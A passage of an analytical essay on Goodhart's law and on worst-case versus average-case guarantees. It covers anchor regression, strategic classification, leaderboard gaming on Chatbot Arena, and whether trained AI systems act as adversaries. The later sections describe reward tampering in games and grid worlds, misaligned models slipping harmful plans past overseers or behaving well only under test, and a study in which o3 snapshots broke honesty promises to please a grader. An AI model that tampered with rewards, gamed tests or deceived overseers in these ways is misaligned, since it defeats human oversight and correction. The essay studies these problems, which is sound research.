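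Manheim objects more broadly that even randomized trials can't reveal causal structure well unless they test every combination of interventions. Ten policies that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations. But a school considering one policy only needs to know the effect of that policy as the school will use it. The objection is much more serious for an AI system that keeps devising new combinations. Manheim also doubts that instructing such a system to limit its impact would help, because it would predict its impact with the same faulty model. When a reader replied that a well-designed system would allow for causal failure and act cautiously, Manheim conceded that it might do this by identifying the areas it doesn't understand. This would only work if the system identified those areas correctly.

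### Causal models as worst-case predictors

No trial can give an average for an intervention that nobody has tried. A causal model can sometimes give a worst-case guarantee instead, as Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) show in *Anchor regression*. Their main example, restated here with a proxy and a goal, has these equations:

M = A + H + noise
G = M + 2H + noise

Let M be how much a student practices and G the student's later skill. H is motivation, which nobody records. The school used a coin flip A, worth +1 or −1, to assign some students more practice than others. H and the noise terms each have variance 1. One extra unit of practice adds one unit of skill, but an ordinary regression of G on M gives a coefficient of 1.67 because students who practice more are more motivated.

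Now suppose that someone changes how much all students practice, replacing the coin flip with a fixed shift v, and predicts skill as b · M. The expected squared error of that prediction is

(1 − b)² · v² + (1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + 1

Unless b is 1, the first term grows without limit as v increases. The causal coefficient therefore has the smallest worst-case error when the shift can be arbitrarily large. More generally, Rothenhäusler and colleagues state that in linear causal models, the causal coefficients are the minimax solution if the possible changes include every intervention on the predictors.

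This protection makes predictions less accurate when the shift is small, because the causal coefficient ignores what practice indicates about motivation. That information is useful as long as students still choose much of their own practice. With b = 1, the squared error is 5 whatever the shift, while the ordinary regression has a lower error for any shift smaller than 2.

Anchor regression is a compromise between the two. It requires an outside variable, the anchor, that moved the system while the data were being collected. Here that is the coin flip A. Writing r for the prediction error G − b · M, the method chooses the b that minimizes

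E[(r − E[r | A])²] + γ · E[(E[r | A])²]

The first term is the part of the squared error that A does not predict, and the second is the part that it does. At γ = 1 the two have equal weight, which gives ordinary least squares. A larger γ more heavily penalizes errors that change with A. As γ goes to infinity, b approaches the instrumental-variables estimate, which in this example is the causal coefficient.

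Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the minimized quantity equals the worst-case squared error over shifts of the kind that A caused in the data, up to √γ times as strong. The table compares the three coefficients using γ = 5, which covers shifts up to about 2.24 times as strong.

| Shift v | Ordinary regression (b = 1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (b = 1.29) | Causal coefficient (b = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
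| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1, as in the data | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 2.24 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

A user can therefore set γ by estimating how much harder someone will push on the proxy than anyone did in the data. If the school will change practice by at most twice as much as the coin flip did, γ = 4 is enough. When the push is only as strong as in the data, γ = 5 raises squared error by 0.43, and full causal protection raises it by 1.33.

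The guarantee covers only the kinds of change that the anchor produced. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes the protected set as amplifications of variation already in the data. If a new group of students is more motivated by t, the causal coefficient's squared error rises by 4t² and the ordinary regression's by only 1.78t². Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example, in which the causal coefficient does worse than ordinary regression no matter how far the hidden cause shifts.

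*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) adds that a predictor that beats the causal one over a chosen set of interventions can lose its advantage if the real interventions come from a much larger set. The paper also covers interventions that cut the link between the hidden cause and the proxy. If the school dictates exactly how much each student practices, the amount of practice gives no information about motivation, and the causal coefficient, b = 1, gives the smallest average error at every level of practice. The average-case and worst-case answers are then the same.

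### Whether causal failure behaves like noise

Gao and colleagues regard causal failure as a generalization of regressional failure and expect the two to look similar in their experiments. In their example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favor length. Optimizing against that model then produces answers that are longer but no better.

The comparison with noise is right for best-of-n, which only selects among answers that the model wrote anyway. Long answers are still more informative on average, and the shared-cause model gives the same shrinkage factor of 1/2 at every score, so the goal keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy. Reinforcement learning, however, changes how the model writes, and padding an answer is an intervention on its length. Suppose training raises the score by 4 and only 1 of that comes from more informative answers.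 The goal then rises by 1, rather than the 2 expected from the shrinkage factor. On a graph this would still look like regressional loss, with a less steep straight line. But a developer who had estimated the slope under μ would expect twice the real gain, so he has to estimate it again from the trained model's answers. If readers dislike padding, the goal may fall.

### Mixed and randomized measures

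When nobody is sure which measures the goal affects, Manheim recommends using several, either combined or chosen at random. Suppose a unit of effort can either fake one measure, raising it by 1, or improve the goal, raising every measure by 0.5. With a single measure, faking raises the score twice as much as improving the goal. With the average of three measures, faking one raises the score by only 0.33, while improving the goal still raises it by 0.5. Choosing one of the three at random after the work is done gives the same expected scores.

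Abram Demski disputed this in the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* If an agent thinks its goal is equally likely to be making paperclips or making staples, he argued, it may make whichever is more efficient and ignore the other. Manheim answered that uncertainty about causes is different, because acting on the true cause tends to raise all the measures that correlate with it, while faking one of those measures does not raise the cause. Demski's point holds when the measures stand for different goals, and Manheim's holds when they are separate effects of the same goal, so the remedy depends on knowing at least a little about the causal structure.

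How well multiple measures prevent gaming depends on whether they have separate weaknesses. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim notes that testing students in more subjects doesn't prevent cheating if they can cheat on every test. Each new measure also gives the designer another weakness to look for. Randomized rewards can seem unfair and weaken motivation.

### When the optimizer chooses the route

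The school chose its own policy and could try it first, but an AI agent trained to maximize a reward chooses its own actions. If changing the measure is easier than doing the task, the agent has a reason to change the measure. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward tampering. The agent may alter the program that computes the reward, the feedback that trains that program, or the program's inputs. Exploiting a badly written reward function without altering any of these does not count as reward tampering.

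In one of their examples, some versions of Super Mario let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this to set its own score. In their other real case, rats in an experiment pressed a button to stimulate an electrode in the brain's pleasure center and forgot to eat and sleep. Many writers therefore call such tampering wireheading.

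*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a grid world in which an agent can increase its reward by changing how the reward is calculated. The agent pushes objects into a goal area and earns 1 point per time step for each diamond there and −1 for each rock. The grid holds one diamond and three rocks, so the agent can earn at most 1 point per step without changing these values. However, the reward's parameters are part of the grid, and the agent can flip a parameter's sign by standing on it. If the agent makes rocks worth +1 and pushes everything into the goal area, it receives 4 points per step, while the intended reward is −2.

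Everitt and colleagues discuss an agent that judges every plan by its current reward function. The agent predicts that flipping the sign would fill the goal area with rocks, scores that outcome at −2, and leaves the sign alone. *Embedded Agency* says this design makes the problem vanish after many other defenses have failed, because the reward function itself evaluates any plan to hack it. But the agent could still gain by corrupting the information the function receives, and preventing that requires a separate design principle. And if the current function is wrong, the agent will still pursue the wrong thing.

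The general argument uses causal diagrams, in which arrows show what can influence what. An agent can gain by changing something only if a path of arrows leads from its decisions through that thing to its reward. If the designer removes every such path through the measuring process, the agent cannot gain by tampering with that process, however capable it becomes. The survey finds that the solutions proposed so far avoid the bad incentives by removing causal links in this way. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) likewise argues that preventing wireheading requires systems whose agents do not control their reward signals and cannot come to control them, and that better-specified rewards will not prevent it.

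This is a worst-case guarantee because it covers every plan the agent could find, but it depends on the diagram being complete. The natural diagram of Super Mario has one path, from the controller through the gameplay to the score, and the bug adds another through the computer's memory.

An average-case guarantee is enough if the designer fixes a short list of actions and tests each one. It may also be enough if tampering would do little harm before someone noticed it, for instance by checking a second measure that the agent cannot reach. If the agent is free to find its own routes, a trial tests only the routes it uses now. One discovery can change its behavior completely, as when the grid-world agent learns what the sign does, and earlier averages do not limit the damage. A worst-case guarantee is then necessary, but it has to cover only access to the measuring process. That is easier than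 bounding the proxy's error for every option, because a designer can list and guard the ways into a computer program much more easily than list everything an agent might do.

Guarding access is hardest when people supply the reward. An agent rewarded for pleasing people has to affect them to do its job, so the designer cannot remove its influence on them. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. *Embedded Agency* describes an extreme case, in which a system that has correctly learned to satisfy human preferences gives people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

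## Adversarial failure: other agents who respond to the measure

A school that forces students to attend spoils attendance as a measure of learning. Students and parents can also spoil a measure, for their own reasons. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might choose its pupils by the number of books their parents own. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, point out that books are cheap, and that parents who knew the rule could fill an attic with unread ones. The records behind the rule may be accurate, but they were collected when parents had no reason to buy books for show.

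With best-of-n or a quantilizer, a designer can work out π from μ and the selection rule. That calculation fails here because people who know the rule change their behavior in ways that depend on it. As with forced attendance, limiting the density ratio doesn't help, since a house with 2,000 unread books may never have occurred under μ.

### Old aims and new incentives

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures by where the other agent's goal comes from. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has a different goal from the regulator's and uses the regulator's measure to achieve it. In a cobra effect, the regulator rewards the measure and so gives the agent a reason to pursue it.

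They connect the first kind with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

In their model of this kind of failure, the agent does not tamper with the measure. Suppose a sports agency decides which players a scout gets to see. The scout selects by M = G + X, where X is the proxy error, and the agency cares only about its commission, C. The agency puts forward players for whom the product C · X is high. Some have a high commission and a large positive error, and others have a low commission and a large negative error. The scout rejects most of the second group because they score low on M. If G, X and C are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then C and C · X are uncorrelated across all players, but their correlation is 0.94 among players who score 4 on M. The scout ends up with overrated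 players who earn the agency high commissions.

The cobra effect is named after a story about colonial India, possibly untrue, in which British officials paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In the model, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the measure, M. The agent then looks for another cause of M that was constant or unobserved in the regulator's data, such as snake farming, and increases it. In Manheim's classroom example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, gives marks for asking questions, and gets questions that interrupt the lesson.

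A regulator has more control over an agent's aim if the regulator's reward created it. Suppose catching a wild cobra costs 2 rupees and raising one costs 5. A reward of 3 rupees would then make hunting profitable but not breeding. If raising a cobra costs less than catching one, no reward can attract hunters without also attracting breeders. Lowering the reward would not deter an agent like the sports agency, which had its own aim from the start.

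### A pass mark that anticipates gaming

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Contestant sees the rule and can change his features before Jury applies it, but each change reduces his payoff by an amount that both players know. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he makes a change only if it gets him accepted and reduces his payoff by less than 2. Jury wants to make the decision that is correct for his original features. Because Jury moves first, it can predict how Contestant would respond to each possible rule and choose the rule that works best after that response.

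Suppose a student needs a true score of at least 0.7 to cope with a course, and applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Applicants can raise their measured scores by memorizing tricks that add nothing to their ability. To get a place, they will put in enough effort to gain up to 0.1, which is their gaming budget.

If the school announces a pass mark of 0.7, everyone with a true score above 0.6 gets in. Unqualified students who gamed the test then make up 10% of applicants and a quarter of those admitted. If the school raises the mark to 0.8, only students with true scores of 0.7 or more can reach it, so the school admits exactly the students it would have admitted at 0.7 if nobody had gamed the test.

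Some rules add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that raising the threshold of any such rule by the most that people can add to their totals gives exactly the error rate the rule had before anyone responded. If the school's test originally misjudged 5% of applicants, it will still misjudge 5% after they respond to the higher threshold.

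However, the higher mark excludes qualified students with true scores between 0.7 and 0.8 who don't game the test, perhaps because they are honest or cannot afford a tutor.

| Share of students who game | Unqualified students admitted at 0.7 | Qualified students excluded at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% of applicants | 0% |
| 75% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 10% |

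If the two errors are equally bad, the school should raise the mark only when more than half the students would game. Even if every student games, qualified students with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 have to pay for places they would otherwise have got for free.

Finding the best rule is harder when applicants can change many features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the cost of a change depends only on how much more expensive the new features are than the old ones, as with buying books. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to locally optimal rules, which no small change would improve.

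### Guarding against feasible responses

The mark of 0.8 guarantees that even in the worst case, a student with a budget of 0.1 can't get in with a true score below 0.7. The guarantee covers only what students can do and would want to do. If the school guarded against every conceivable error, it would have to assume that anyone could present any score. The score would then be useless, and the school's best rule would be to reject everyone, including the 30% who are qualified.

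Most agents pursue their own goals with limited resources and are not trying to cause the designer's worst outcome. Hardt and colleagues make this point against earlier work that treated such problems as zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. For example, when a good college admits a good student, both gain. A worst-case guarantee should therefore cover only the responses that are feasible for the agent and serve its goal.

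In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) measured what a designer gains by narrowing the set in this way. Adversarial training, the usual way to protect an image classifier, prepares it for an attacker who benefits from any mistake. But a seller in an online market, for example, wants a product to look more expensive, not cheaper. Ehrenberg and colleagues listed the goals an opponent might have and trained the classifier against the worst of them. If the list contains every possible goal, this is the same as adversarial training.

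In one experiment, the classifier sorted pictures into ten classes of animals and vehicles, and the opponent gained only by making an animal look like a vehicle or the reverse. The table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly.

| Classifier trained against | No attack | Opponent who wants animals and vehicles confused | Opponent who wants any mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
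| Opponents who want animals and vehicles confused | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Opponents who want any mistake | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

The narrower defense is 6 points better against the opponent it is designed for and 5 points better when there is no attack, but 12 points worse against an opponent who wants any mistake. Knowing the opponent's aim gained only 3 points when the opponent wanted confusions within a category, such as a dog classified as a cat, because those mistakes are the easiest to cause and ordinary adversarial training already concentrates on them.

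The designer also needs to know the budget. Suppose the school knows only that it lies between 0 and 0.1. A mark of 0.7 wrongly admits 10% of applicants if the budget is 0.1, and a mark of 0.8 wrongly excludes 10% if it is 0. A mark of 0.75 is wrong about at most 5% in either case, so it is a more cautious choice than 0.8, the mark that assumes the largest possible budget. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld explain that some gaming helps the designer, because a qualified person whom the rule would have rejected can correct the mistake by gaming. They recommend choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case error over all plausible costs of gaming, and give efficient algorithms for finding such a rule when the rules are linear.

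In the school example, a small mistake about the budget causes a small error. With many features the damage can be much greater, because people spend their effort on whichever feature costs least to change. If a point on that feature costs 0.01 instead of the expected 0.02, they can move twice as far. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any wrong guess about costs, however close, there is a population on which a rule that looked perfect does no better than chance. In a less contrived case they work out, there are two equally large groups whose scores are normally distributed. If each group's average is three standard deviations from the threshold, a rule based on the right costs is wrong about 0.1% of the time. If the designer's estimate of how far people can raise their scores is off by three standard deviations, the error rate is about 25%. If it is off by six, the error rate is about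 50%.

Hardt and colleagues got more encouraging results with 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They guessed how hard it would be for spammers to change 15 features of a message, such as by removing a link, and then deliberately introduced errors into these guesses. Their classifier still beat a standard one, even when spammers gamed only a little. But the spammers were simulated and always responded optimally given the true difficulty of each change, so the experiment doesn't show how well anyone can predict real spammers.

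An average-case forecast is enough when the designer knows how agents will respond and that response stays the same. The school could announce its mark, let a year's students respond, and record how the admitted students cope with the course. If next year's students have the same budget, the error rate should be about the same. But if a new app halves the effort of memorizing tricks, the budget rises to 0.2, and the mark of 0.8 again admits unqualified students making up 10% of applicants. A trial also doesn't help when the first decision has to be right, as Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld note of some public policy.

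Without a reliable forecast, the designer needs a guarantee that holds for all plausible budgets and aims. If nobody can rule out any aim, as some fear will be true of an AI system in training, the designer again has to guard against every error the agent could cause.

### Keeping the rule secret

Students who don't know what the school measures can't aim at it. Manheim adds that if they understand the goal, they may pursue that instead. But people learn about a secret measure by seeing who gets rewarded, and staff whose own results depend on it may leak it. He therefore thinks secrecy works best for measures replaced after one use, like exam questions. A designer can also choose part of the measure, such as the weights, after everyone has acted. This makes gaming harder but lets a dishonest official favor whomever he likes.

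A partial leak of the rule can cause more errors than publishing it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the error rate when people respond to their best guess about the rule, minus the error rate when they know it. Suppose the school sets its pass mark at 0.8 and keeps it secret, but students come to believe it is 0.79. Those with true scores between 0.7 and 0.79 raise their scores only to 0.79, and those just above 0.79 do nothing because they think they have already passed, so the school rejects both groups. The students' guess was wrong about only 1% of applicants, but it causes the school to wrongly reject 10%, when it would have wrongly rejected none had it published the rule.

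Secrecy can also reduce the error. If the school had kept its mark at 0.7 and students believed it was 0.69, the unqualified students would stop just short of the real mark, and the error would fall from 10% to zero. In this example, secrecy helps a school that ignored gaming and harms one that planned for it. Real students would probably aim a little above their best guess, which would reduce both effects.

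In experiments with loan applications, Ghalme and colleagues found that keeping the rule secret could do quite a lot of harm, especially to applicants with few social connections, who had less information from which to guess it. Outsiders may also pool what they know. In Germany, volunteers gathered data from the public to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

### Adding chance

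A fixed pass mark encourages gaming because a tiny gain near it can decide whether a student gets in. Suppose the school instead admits nobody below 0.65 and everybody above 0.75, with the chance of admission rising steadily from 0 to 1 in between. Raising a score by 0.01 now adds at most 10 percentage points to the chance of a place, which is worth exactly the effort it takes. Students gain nothing by gaming, so we can assume they don't do it. The school then makes the wrong decision for 2.5% of applicants.

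The fixed mark of 0.8 made no errors, but qualified students between 0.7 and 0.8 spent on average half the value of a place to reach it. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) measure efficiency as accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming. If a place is worth 1, the random rule is 97.5% efficient and the fixed mark is 95% efficient. They show that the most efficient rule must involve chance.

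They also observe that such a rule is unstable. Once students stop gaming, the school sees their true scores and could avoid all errors by switching to a fixed mark of 0.7. Students who expect this switch will start gaming again. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), the designer announces the probabilities in advance, but this deters gaming only if people trust the designer to keep to them. Braverman and Garg suggest making the information noisier instead. If the test adds a random error of up to 0.05 in either direction to every score, a fixed mark of 0.7 gives students the same chances as the random rule, and the school can't undo the noise because it never sees the original scores.

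Repeated attempts defeat this kind of protection. A student with a true score of 0.675 has a 25% chance of getting in each time he applies, and a 76% chance of getting in at least once in five attempts.

### Private testing on a chatbot leaderboard

Developers of language models have had the same opportunity on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into a score for each model.

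*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site, then released one and never published the other scores. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

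To measure the benefit, they entered two pairs of their own models.

| Models entered | Lower score | Higher score | Other models ranked in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 | 1069 | 4 |
| Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 | 1097 | 9 |

They also simulated the practice, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. One passage reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, and another reports about 100 points from testing 10.

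LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary, and that the scores of the identical copies differ by no more than the margin of error. It estimated that a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also said that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for.

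LMArena is right that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, the gap is about one standard error. A developer can still benefit from noise by publishing the higher of two identical copies' scores, which would overstate the model's score by about 6 points on average. The gap between the two different versions is a little over two standard errors, so voters probably preferred one of them. New votes remove the part of a gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from choosing the version that suits the site's voters.

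LMArena considers that second part a benefit, because it helps developers find their best models. That is true if the goal is to please the people who vote there. Another of the paper's experiments is more relevant to someone who wants a generally capable model. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't carry over to the site. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two, but a correlation among existing models may not hold once developers train for the test.

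In their first public reply, the operators said they publish only the score of the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison thought this avoided the main issue. He answered that developers who can test dozens of versions and publish only the best have a strong incentive to game the system.

LMArena has promised that when a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. The new votes correct for lucky scores but not for versions chosen to suit the voters. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score and limit how many versions a developer can test, for example to three at a time. A limit reduces both problems, because choosing the best of three versions makes any result at most three times as likely as testing only one would. The limit must also cover successive rounds of testing, but the operators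 can enforce it without knowing how a developer might exploit the votes.

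## Whether a trained AI system should be treated as the adversary

The companies that tested dozens of models on Chatbot Arena were outsiders trying to do well on someone else's measure. A company that trains an AI system may create the same problem for itself, because the system may learn how it is measured and get a high score without doing the job. In that case, the company needs a guarantee that covers every way the system might find to do this. Otherwise, ordinary test results may be enough.

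### The model and the algorithm that trains it

Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, separates two often-confused reasons for expecting the worst. One is that something is optimizing against us. If ten clever people check every action proposed by a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, the AI will probably still find a harmful action that they miss, even if such actions are a tiny fraction of those possible. The other reason is that most available options are bad, so even a process that doesn't seek harm will probably pick a bad one.

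The two reasons apply to different parts of AI development. A misaligned model may look for ways past its overseers, so blocking only some of them achieves little. But the training algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score, isn't searching for a misaligned model. If half the models it might produce are aligned, the developer has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. Shlegeris says he had been getting one such argument wrong until the day before he wrote about it.

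Training may rarely produce a misaligned model, but such a model can still be very likely to do harm. Suppose, for illustration, that training produces a misaligned model one time in a thousand, and that one in a thousand of the plans open to that model would do harm and get past the overseers. If the model can search through its plans, it will use a harmful one nearly every time.

Shlegeris suggests that we can tell which argument we are making by asking how we would answer someone who calls the failure far-fetched. If the argument is that the system is optimizing against us, we can agree that the harmful action is strange and point to the process that selects for it. The skeptic then has to show that there is no such process, that harmful actions don't exist, or that they are too hard to find. If the argument is that most options are bad, we have to deny that the failure is strange, and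 the discussion turns to how common it is.

Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although they agree that this is usually false. They do so because a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening. Some alignment research makes pessimistic assumptions for the same reason, so these assumptions are not forecasts.

Shlegeris is right that what matters for training is how common bad models are, but the developer needs to know how common they are among models that pass his tests. Suppose one model in 1,000 is strategic and behaves well whenever it is tested, while only one in 100 of the others passes. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will end up with a strategic one about 9% of the time. Selecting on the test makes strategic models 91 times as common as they were before testing, although the developer didn't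 intend this and the algorithm wasn't designed to do it. Real training adjusts one model instead of drawing thousands at random, so the figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

There is some reason to think the effect is real. Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training language models on human judgments, believes that current training methods produce models that want high scores, and that penalizing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026).

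### The case for expecting an adversary

A system can put adversarial pressure on a measure without being hostile. For example, an AI tutor might have a planner that proposes lessons, a model that predicts their results, and a learned value function that estimates how good those results are. The tutor carries out the plan with the highest estimate. The value function estimates learning from the quality of the pupils' essays, and this estimate was accurate in training because the pupils wrote their own. But a plan in which the tutor dictates the essays would score higher than any lesson, and a planner that searches widely enough will find that plan the same way it finds good lessons.

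This is another case of Goodhart's Curse, with the system's own planner as the optimizer. Dictating the essays is the available plan that the planner scores highest.

*Embedded Agency* adds that when developers don't know how to solve a problem directly, they find such systems by searching a large space of possible programs for one that performs well. If the space is rich enough, some of the programs will themselves be optimizers with their own goals, which have to produce good results only in the cases the search checks. The developer can therefore go wrong both by choosing a measure that misstates what he wants and by selecting a program that pursues something other than the measure.

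A capable program of this kind might realize that the developer is selecting among programs. It could then perform well just to be kept, while watching for signs that training is over. Demski and Garrabrant class this as adversarial Goodhart because the search space contains an agent that responds to the choice of proxy.

Good performance in machine learning usually means a low average error, but a strategic system would save its errors for the moments when they do the most damage. Its test results would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave in deployment.

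The density-ratio bound limits how far the average harm in deployment can exceed the average harm in tests. Let q be the share of test situations that the program can't tell from deployment, and suppose that the tests otherwise resemble deployment. Situations that look real are then 1/q times as common in deployment as in testing, so if the average harm in tests is c, the average harm in deployment is at most c/q. If the program mistakes a fifth of the tests for deployment, average harm in deployment can be up to five times what it was in tests. If it recognizes every test, q is zero and the test average gives no limit.

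When q is small, c is hard to estimate. If q is one in a thousand, a trial of 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of containing no situation that looks real to the program. In that case, the developer would see perfect behavior but learn nothing about how the program would behave in deployment.

Demski and Garrabrant also ask how much testing would be enough if nobody could understand a program's code. In their simplified problem, a good program prints 1 forever, and printing a single 0 is a catastrophe. Some programs print 1 for a long time before their first 0, so to be certain that a program of a given length is safe, we would have to watch it for longer than the longest such delay among programs of that length. This delay grows faster with length than any function a computer can calculate. Averaging over programs doesn't help, because the number of programs grows only exponentially with length.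 Even if every other program printed 0 immediately, the average delay would be roughly the longest delay divided by the number of programs, which also grows faster than any such function.

The result shows that testing alone can't provide certainty, but that enormous average comes from a handful of programs that wait an extraordinarily long time. Shlegeris's question applies to these programs too. If they are rare among the programs that training produces, and the developer's tests don't make them much more common, the developer will probably never encounter one.

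### Values that a system has no reason to search for flaws

Skeptics accept that a system whose only aim is a high score from a grader (whatever judges its plans or results) will look for the grader's mistakes. Some doubt that anyone will ever build a grader that can withstand a system of similar intelligence. But skeptics think developers create the need for a flawless grader by choosing a design in which the grader's verdict is the system's goal.

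Two scouts rate players on the same scoring sheet and hire whoever scores highest. One wants his club to win, and the other wants high scores. In an ordinary season they hire the same players. Then both discover that the sheet gives full marks to any player whose age is left blank. The scout who wants to win corrects the sheet, because hiring those players wouldn't win games, while the other hires as many of them as he can. The first scout can manage with a flawed sheet because he has no reason to look for its flaws and a good reason to avoid them.

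People are often like the first scout. Nobody could write down their values as a formula that would hold up under an unlimited search for its worst errors, yet most people act on their values fairly reliably. They consider a few plans similar to ones that worked before, and they would distrust a plan designed to sound as convincing as possible.

The skeptics add that grading a system during training need not make it care about grades. Reward strengthens whatever habits of thought produced the rewarded behavior. If the tutor earned its rewards by teaching, it may come to want pupils who learn. It has never been rewarded for dictating an essay, so it has no habit of thought that would lead it to do so.

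The main reply is that the tutor may not recognize the flaw as a flaw. If it counts any pupil who hands in a good essay as having learned, it will see dictating the essay as an unusually effective lesson. Similarly, evolution favored people who desired sex because sex led to children. People then invented contraception, and few who use it think they are exploiting an error in their own desires. A system may therefore be in conflict with its designers without any internal conflict.

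Both sides agree that if a system scores every possible plan and favors the highest-scoring one, its value function must have no reachable flaws. They also agree that a capable system could think of plans unlike any in its training. They disagree about whether it would pursue the plans that its value function overrates. One side expects training to pass the value function's errors on to the planner. If the function overrates polished prose, for example, the planner learns to seek polish and will look for new ways to achieve it in new situations. The other side answers that the planner learns only from situations it has met, so its habits will keep leading it back to situations like those, where the value function is accurate.

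This disagreement is partly about whether the density ratio has a useful limit. The skeptics imagine a system that draws plans from its learned habits and takes the best of them. They compare it to generating 10,000 pictures with a program that makes realistic faces and keeping those that a face detector rates highest. Some meaningless patterns would fool the detector completely, but the program almost never makes one. If it makes one in every billion pictures, the chance that the 10,000 include one is about 1 in 100,000. This method, best-of-n, can make no picture more than 10,000 times as common as before, so an average-case guarantee still works. The other side imagines a planner so inventive that the ratio has no useful limit.

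The skeptics are right that a system can plan without attacking its own values. This helps a developer only if training produces a system like the first scout. Test results can't show that while the scoring sheet is accurate, because both scouts then hire the same players.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

One way to tell the scouts apart is to change what they believe about the sheet. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research did the equivalent with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), changing what the models believed their grader rewards. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on that belief.

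In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain behavior and users or company leaders who wanted the opposite. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If the first copy then showed the behavior more than the second, the model was following the grader's preferences over those of the users or company leaders.

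Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader would not have worked. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain style of code may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. Højmark and colleagues ran into a similar problem in early trials. A model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Setting two preferences against each other removes this ambiguity. The method was also tested on short programming tasks with three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each was trying to please.

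The main experiment used snapshots of o3, an older OpenAI model, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
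| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training. Across 14 coding evaluations of style, such as the choice of quotation marks, later snapshots also sided with the grader more. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and company leaders, the results changed comparatively little during training.

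These results count against the hope that training with a grader leaves a model indifferent to the grader. The late snapshot was often honest only when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. But the experiment doesn't show that the model searched for its grader's mistakes, since the documents told it what the grader rewarded. It also doesn't show how much the behavior would have changed with safety training. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of situation they tested, because these were mostly coding tasks, where graders are especially prominent.

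The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that others had trained to cheat on tests. This version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary one. Learning to exploit one flawed measure therefore seems to make a model more responsive to graders in general.

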